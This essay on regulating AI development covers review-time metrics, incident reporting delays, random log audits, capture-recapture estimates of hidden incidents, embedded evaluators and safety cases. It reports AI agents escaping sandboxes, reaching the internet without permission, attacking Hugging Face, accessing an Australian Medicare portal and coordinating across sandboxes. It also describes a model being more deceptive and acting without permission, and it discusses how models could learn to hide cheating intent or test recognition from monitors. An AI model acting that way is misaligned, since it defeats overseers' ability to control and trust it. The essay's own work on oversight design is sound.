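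### Counting what a fast review missed

Incentives to cut costs led to longer power cuts at American electricity companies, but when regulators also set explicit service standards, these offset the increase. European air traffic control also paired its cost targets with a safety target, but that target measured procedures and rarely hindered cost cutting. To be useful, a measure paired with a speed target has to get worse when people rush.

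AI regulators could measure the share of serious faults discovered only after a review ends. Suppose reviewers who had 90 days with each model found 18 of the 20 serious faults discovered within a year of release, but found only 14 of 20 after their time was cut to 30 days. The share they missed would have risen from 10% to 30%, and officials who counted only the days saved would not see the increase.

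British regulators could adopt this measure now, because the government let them choose their own metrics for AI. With only 20 faults in each group, a difference this large could easily be due to chance. The count also depends on how hard people look for faults after release, so the reviewers should not do the counting. At first, the figure would work better as a monitoring indicator than as a target.

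### A speed-up of 1.97

In August 2026 Anthropic published a risk report that put its researchers' speed-up from AI at less than twofold. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate there was just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

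METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

Nobody can measure the speed of research well enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2.00. If a rule required a full set of extra safeguards at 2.00 and none below it, a developer would have a strong reason to argue over a difference of 0.03. If the safeguards instead increased steadily from none at 1.5 to the full set at 2.5, a developer would need 47% of them at 1.97 and 50% at 2.00, so it would gain little by arguing.

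The same idea applies to targets for regulators. A government could judge an agency on its average decision time over three years, and neither praise nor blame it for results within a reasonable range (a null zone). A reviewer who found a problem late could then spend another two weeks on it without hurting the agency's record. The evidence for softer targets like these is indirect. The NRC's staff recommended null zones and long averages for reactor schemes, and drug approvals bunch before deadlines, which shows that sharp thresholds change what reviewers do. Neither proves that softer targets prevent accidents. No AI regulator appears to use a null zone.

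Long averages would be a mistake when measuring the safety of the models themselves, because one dangerous model could do great harm even if the others were safe. OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, about a month after GPT-6 Astra, so a three-year average could cover dozens of models.

### Near misses and the price of reporting them

There were warnings before the attack on Hugging Face. According to Not For Private Gain, the trouble began when models in training found a way to reach the internet without permission, about two months before OpenAI disclosed the attack. A team at OpenAI also noticed that agents working on separate tasks in different sandboxes were communicating with each other. If several developers had been reporting such near misses to one outside body, it might have recognised the pattern and warned the others.

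Protected reporting would apply European aviation's "just culture" to AI, so that nobody is punished for promptly reporting an honest mistake. The NRC feared that payments tied to its safety ratings would keep plant staff from speaking up, which suggests why this protection matters. Neither example proves that it reduces accidents.

California's lawsuit against OpenAI shows the difficulty. OpenAI told the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that these were incidents the company reported, not 80 confirmed attacks. When Bonta sued on 16 November, he called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents", according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. OpenAI replied that the suit singled it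 out over a problem every major AI laboratory had identified. No court has ruled on the claims.

The state is seeking $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted each incident as one violation, 80 incidents would cost a defendant $200,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. The publicity probably matters more. Another developer could conclude that it is safer not to count its near misses.

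But California also alleges that OpenAI refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about and answered subpoenas largely with public information and redacted messages (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). If this is true, a promise of leniency would have rewarded a company for withholding evidence. Protection should therefore depend on a prompt and complete report, and prosecutors should remain free to use evidence they obtain elsewhere. It would also help to have separate bodies collect reports and bring lawsuits.

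The EU AI Act's duty to report serious incidents is a poor source of information about near misses, because the act defines these incidents by the harm they cause. The EU's voluntary 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI asks for a first report within two to fifteen days, depending on the harm, with a limit of five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. A model's escape that harmed nobody could fall outside these rules. OpenAI applies the risk processes in its framework for California and EU law to released models, but only in some cases to models it uses internally.

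### Eighty-four days

On 18 June 2026 OpenAI's agents gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government received notice 84 days later, on 10 September. Until then it could not check what data the agents had seen or fix the weakness they had used.

This delay is a useful indicator because both dates are fairly hard to manipulate. The portal's operator has its own access records and knows when the notice arrived, so it can check the developer's account. A count of incidents has no such outside check. The delay can also be informative when nobody was hurt.

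By comparison, OpenAI says Britain's AI Security Institute told it on 3 August that models had gone beyond the scope of a test that began on 25 July, a delay of at most nine days. But the institute was running the test and presumably watching it, while the Australian government did not know that any test was under way.

A single figure for delay does not distinguish a developer that was slow to discover the access from one that knew for weeks and said nothing. Regulators should record three dates for each incident: when it happened, when the developer discovered it and when the affected organisation was told. A long interval between the first two dates suggests poor monitoring, while a long interval between the last two suggests reluctance to report or a slow internal process.

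A strict target for total delay could discourage companies from looking for old incidents. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI said it was carrying out a broader review of its models' activity and notifying affected organisations. Any old incidents found in such a review would count as long delays, so a company that never searched its records would score better. The regulator could set a deadline for the second interval, which the developer controls, and monitor the first without setting a target for it.

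### Sampling the records

An audit could find incidents that a developer has missed or concealed. AI agents leave detailed records of their commands and messages, but there are far too many for people to read them all, so auditors can check a random sample.

Suppose 2% of a company's records contain a serious event. The chance that one randomly chosen record is clean is 0.98, so the chance that 150 are all clean is 0.98¹⁵⁰, or about 4.8%. A random sample of 150 therefore has about a 95% chance of including at least one serious event. This is the 3/*n* rule again, since 3/150 is 2%. That chance is almost the same whether the company has 10,000 records or 10 million, so a small team can check a very large company this way.

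The auditors also have to recognise the event when they read the record. If they recognise only half of such events, the chance of finding one falls to about 78%. A sample of this size is reliable only for fairly common problems. If one record in 1,000 contained a serious event, 150 records would have only a 14% chance of including one, and a 95% chance would require about 3,000 records. For the rarest events, auditors should also examine all the records that automatic monitors flagged, plus a random sample of those the monitors passed.

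None of this works if the developer can edit the records or choose which ones the auditors see. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, proposed guidelines for training. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that the guidelines include storing agents' records in a form that nobody can alter. OpenAI wanted to make investigations reliable, and the same storage would also make random audits much harder to cheat.

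### Estimating what nobody found

If the developer and an independent auditor each search for incidents, the overlap between their lists gives an estimate of how many incidents both missed. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way, by marking some, releasing them and counting how many turn up in a second catch.

Suppose a developer reports 40 incidents, an auditor finds 25, and 10 appear on both lists. The auditor found 10 of the developer's 40, or a quarter. If the auditor also found a quarter of all incidents, the 25 on its list are a quarter of the total. The estimated total is therefore

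40 × 25 / 10 = 100.

The two lists together contain 40 + 25 − 10 = 55 different incidents, so neither side saw the other 45 of the estimated 100. A regulator that relied on the developer's list would have believed there were 40. The estimate is rough because it depends heavily on the 10 shared incidents. Chance alone could put the true total anywhere from about 60 to 130.

The calculation also assumes independence, meaning that the auditor is as likely to find an incident the developer reported as one the developer did not. This is often false, because some incidents are easier for everyone to find. Suppose there are 100 incidents, 50 obvious and 50 so well hidden that nobody finds them. The developer finds 40 of the obvious ones and the auditor finds 25 of them, including about 20 that the developer also found. The estimate is then 40 × 25 / 20 = 50, half the true total.

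If auditors deliberately avoid what the developer has already reported, the overlap is too small and the estimate is too high. An overlap of 5, for example, would give an estimated total of 200. When neither side avoids the other's findings, the estimate is usually too low, so regulators should normally treat it as a minimum.

A developer could exploit this by steering auditors towards incidents it has already reported. If all 25 of the auditor's incidents were also on the developer's list, the estimated total would be 40, and the developer's reporting would look complete. Auditors therefore have to choose for themselves where to look and whom to talk to. No one has published a second list to compare with OpenAI's 80 or so incidents, so nobody outside the company can estimate how many more there were.

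### Who examines AI developers now

The main new arrangement is the *embedded evaluator*, an outside researcher who works inside a developer with some of an employee's access. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR staff company hardware, office space and access similar to that of its own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They did not get access to customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models.

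OpenAI announced its own programme with four outside organisations on 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* give the terms of two of the projects. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes terms for the others.

| Evaluator and developer | What it examines | Terms |
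|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Six people; no company veto, but narrow redactions |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | The biological and chemical weapons chapter of a risk report | Needs the company's approval to publish |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models secretly work against their developer | Six people for four months; two public reports after redactions |
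| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own behaviour tests | Six weeks on site |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in the largest reinforcement learning run, and the monitors meant to catch it | Chooses its own priorities within the agreed access |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers; also publishes findings |

In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo must also involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation with any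 employee the company has not approved in advance, which makes a confidential warning almost impossible. OpenAI replied that no standards for this work exist yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen their access over time.

Evaluators vary in how independent they are. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they examine. According to METR's *Featured Research*, METR takes no payment for evaluations, although developers give it free access to their models. Accenture, another of Anthropic's evaluators, is less independent. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays Accenture directly and that the two companies already run a joint business group.

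In every case, the developer chose the evaluator. An evaluator that wants to be invited back has a reason to be lenient, even if it is unpaid. The Gujarat experiment removed both the choice and the incentive, and factories then polluted less. An AI regulator could copy it by funding audits through a levy on developers and drawing auditors at random from those with the right expertise.

Illinois will require annual audits from 2028, and California's AB 1405 provides for a public register of AI auditors. Regulators could draw auditors at random from this register, but the register alone does not stop a developer from picking the most lenient auditor on it. Illinois's audits would have the same weakness if developers hired their own auditors, as firms did under Gujarat's old system.

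The practical objection is that too few people are qualified to audit. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of the consultancy Suzu Labs says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He expects a team that size to spend most of its time keeping up with documents. Random sampling reduces the reading, but six people still cannot interview hundreds of staff or repeat every test. Assigning auditors at random could make the shortage worse, because some would have to learn an unfamiliar company's systems each time.

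### Safety evidence before the next stage

The FAA let Boeing build more 737s only after reviewing the company's production system. An AI regulator could similarly limit how many people use a model, which tools it can control or how long it can work unsupervised, and relax each limit when the evidence supports doing so.

Limited release produces evidence that laboratory tests cannot. If a service that would receive 10 million requests a day at full release starts with 1% of them, it will answer 3 million in 30 days. If there are no serious failures, the 3/*n* rule excludes rates above about one in a million, provided that somebody would have noticed a failure. Because the requests are real, a model that recognises tests is less likely to distort the result. But this approach suits only harms that society can tolerate on a small scale. It would be reckless to use it to find out whether a model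 would help someone make a biological weapon.

Limits on release also come too late for some risks. One of the models that attacked Hugging Face had not been released to the public. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the finished model could not have prevented the attack, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

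OpenAI's September guidelines address this gap with *safety cases*, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) explains that other safety-critical industries have long used them. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed using them for decisions about developing or deploying AI. OpenAI now says that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses *reinforcement learning*, in which a model learns from rewards for its results.

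OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. The guidelines cover a model's training but not its later use. They are also the company's own, so no regulator can stop a training run on the grounds that its safety argument is weak.

OpenAI scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because internal tests found that it was more deceptive than its predecessor and went ahead with tasks without asking permission. The decision was costly, which is some evidence that the company takes its tests seriously. It does not show what OpenAI would do if the evidence were ambiguous or a competitor were about to overtake the company.

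Ambiguous evidence is common. METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report that covered automated research and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a staff survey with a small sample and imprecise questions. METR could publish this criticism but had no power to hold back a model. Under a binding limit, Anthropic would have had to find better evidence before going further.

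A developer writing its own safety case will look for evidence that supports it. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that developers state specific claims and outsiders try to disprove them. One of the claims Apollo will examine at OpenAI is that models have not tried to undermine their developer's controls during internal use. A single clear counterexample would disprove this, which makes it a much better claim to test than "our safeguards are adequate".

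### When people or models game the safety measure

Any of these measures could become a target that people game. A developer could classify an escape as a software fault, delay officially "discovering" an incident, or train a model to do well on a known test. These risks are a good reason not to pay companies or staff according to a single safety score.

Models could also game a measure. OpenAI recommends that the automatic graders used to reward a model during training should not see its written reasoning. Otherwise, the model could learn to stop writing down its intention to cheat, and the people monitoring it would lose that warning. As with the NRC's safety ratings, the remedy is to keep the information used to find problems separate from the information used for rewards.

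OpenAI also recommends that developers track how often a model recognises a test and set a limit above which work must stop. This recommendation is harder to protect in the same way. The limit would catch a model that openly mentions the test, but training could teach the model not to mention it. The developer would then stay within the limit with a less transparent model.

Using several measures from different sources makes gaming harder. An employee can hide an incident from a developer's count just by leaving it out. The company could hide it from a random audit and the affected organisation as well only by altering protected records and hoping that the other organisation kept none. Determined cheats may still succeed, but the alternative is to rely on speed and cost figures alone, which contain no information about safety even when everyone is honest.

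### The costs of delay and secrecy

The six designs differ greatly in how much they slow development. An auditor who spends two hours on each of 150 records needs 300 hours, and the developer can keep working in the meantime. A limit that stays in place until the evidence improves can delay a useful product for months. OpenAI acknowledges that its new requirements slow its releases. If a delayed model would have helped hospitals diagnose patients or companies repair insecure software, the delay also harms the people who would have benefited.

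Pauses also set developers back further as development speeds up. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that METR found Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, a developer loses as much progress in a three-month pause as it did before in a six-month one. A company that pauses alone may lose its lead to a less careful one. OpenAI therefore wants developers to adopt common thresholds and show at each one that their safeguards are adequate, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). OpenAI has not yet said where the first threshold should be or how a developer would pass it.

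Secrecy makes all of these checks less convincing to the public. METR could share its main conclusions about risk in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He argued that publishing exactly what was speeding up the company's research would show competitors how to go faster, which would increase the risks METR was worried about.

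That is a reasonable argument for some redactions, but it is also convenient for Anthropic, and outsiders cannot tell which redactions it justifies. METR has the right to say what kinds of evidence are missing, which at least lets readers see which conclusions they have to take on trust. METR had less freedom when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, because OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve what it published (METR, 2026). A regulator could reduce the need for trust without publishing the secrets by choosing a second team to review the same evidence and say whether it reached the same conclusion.
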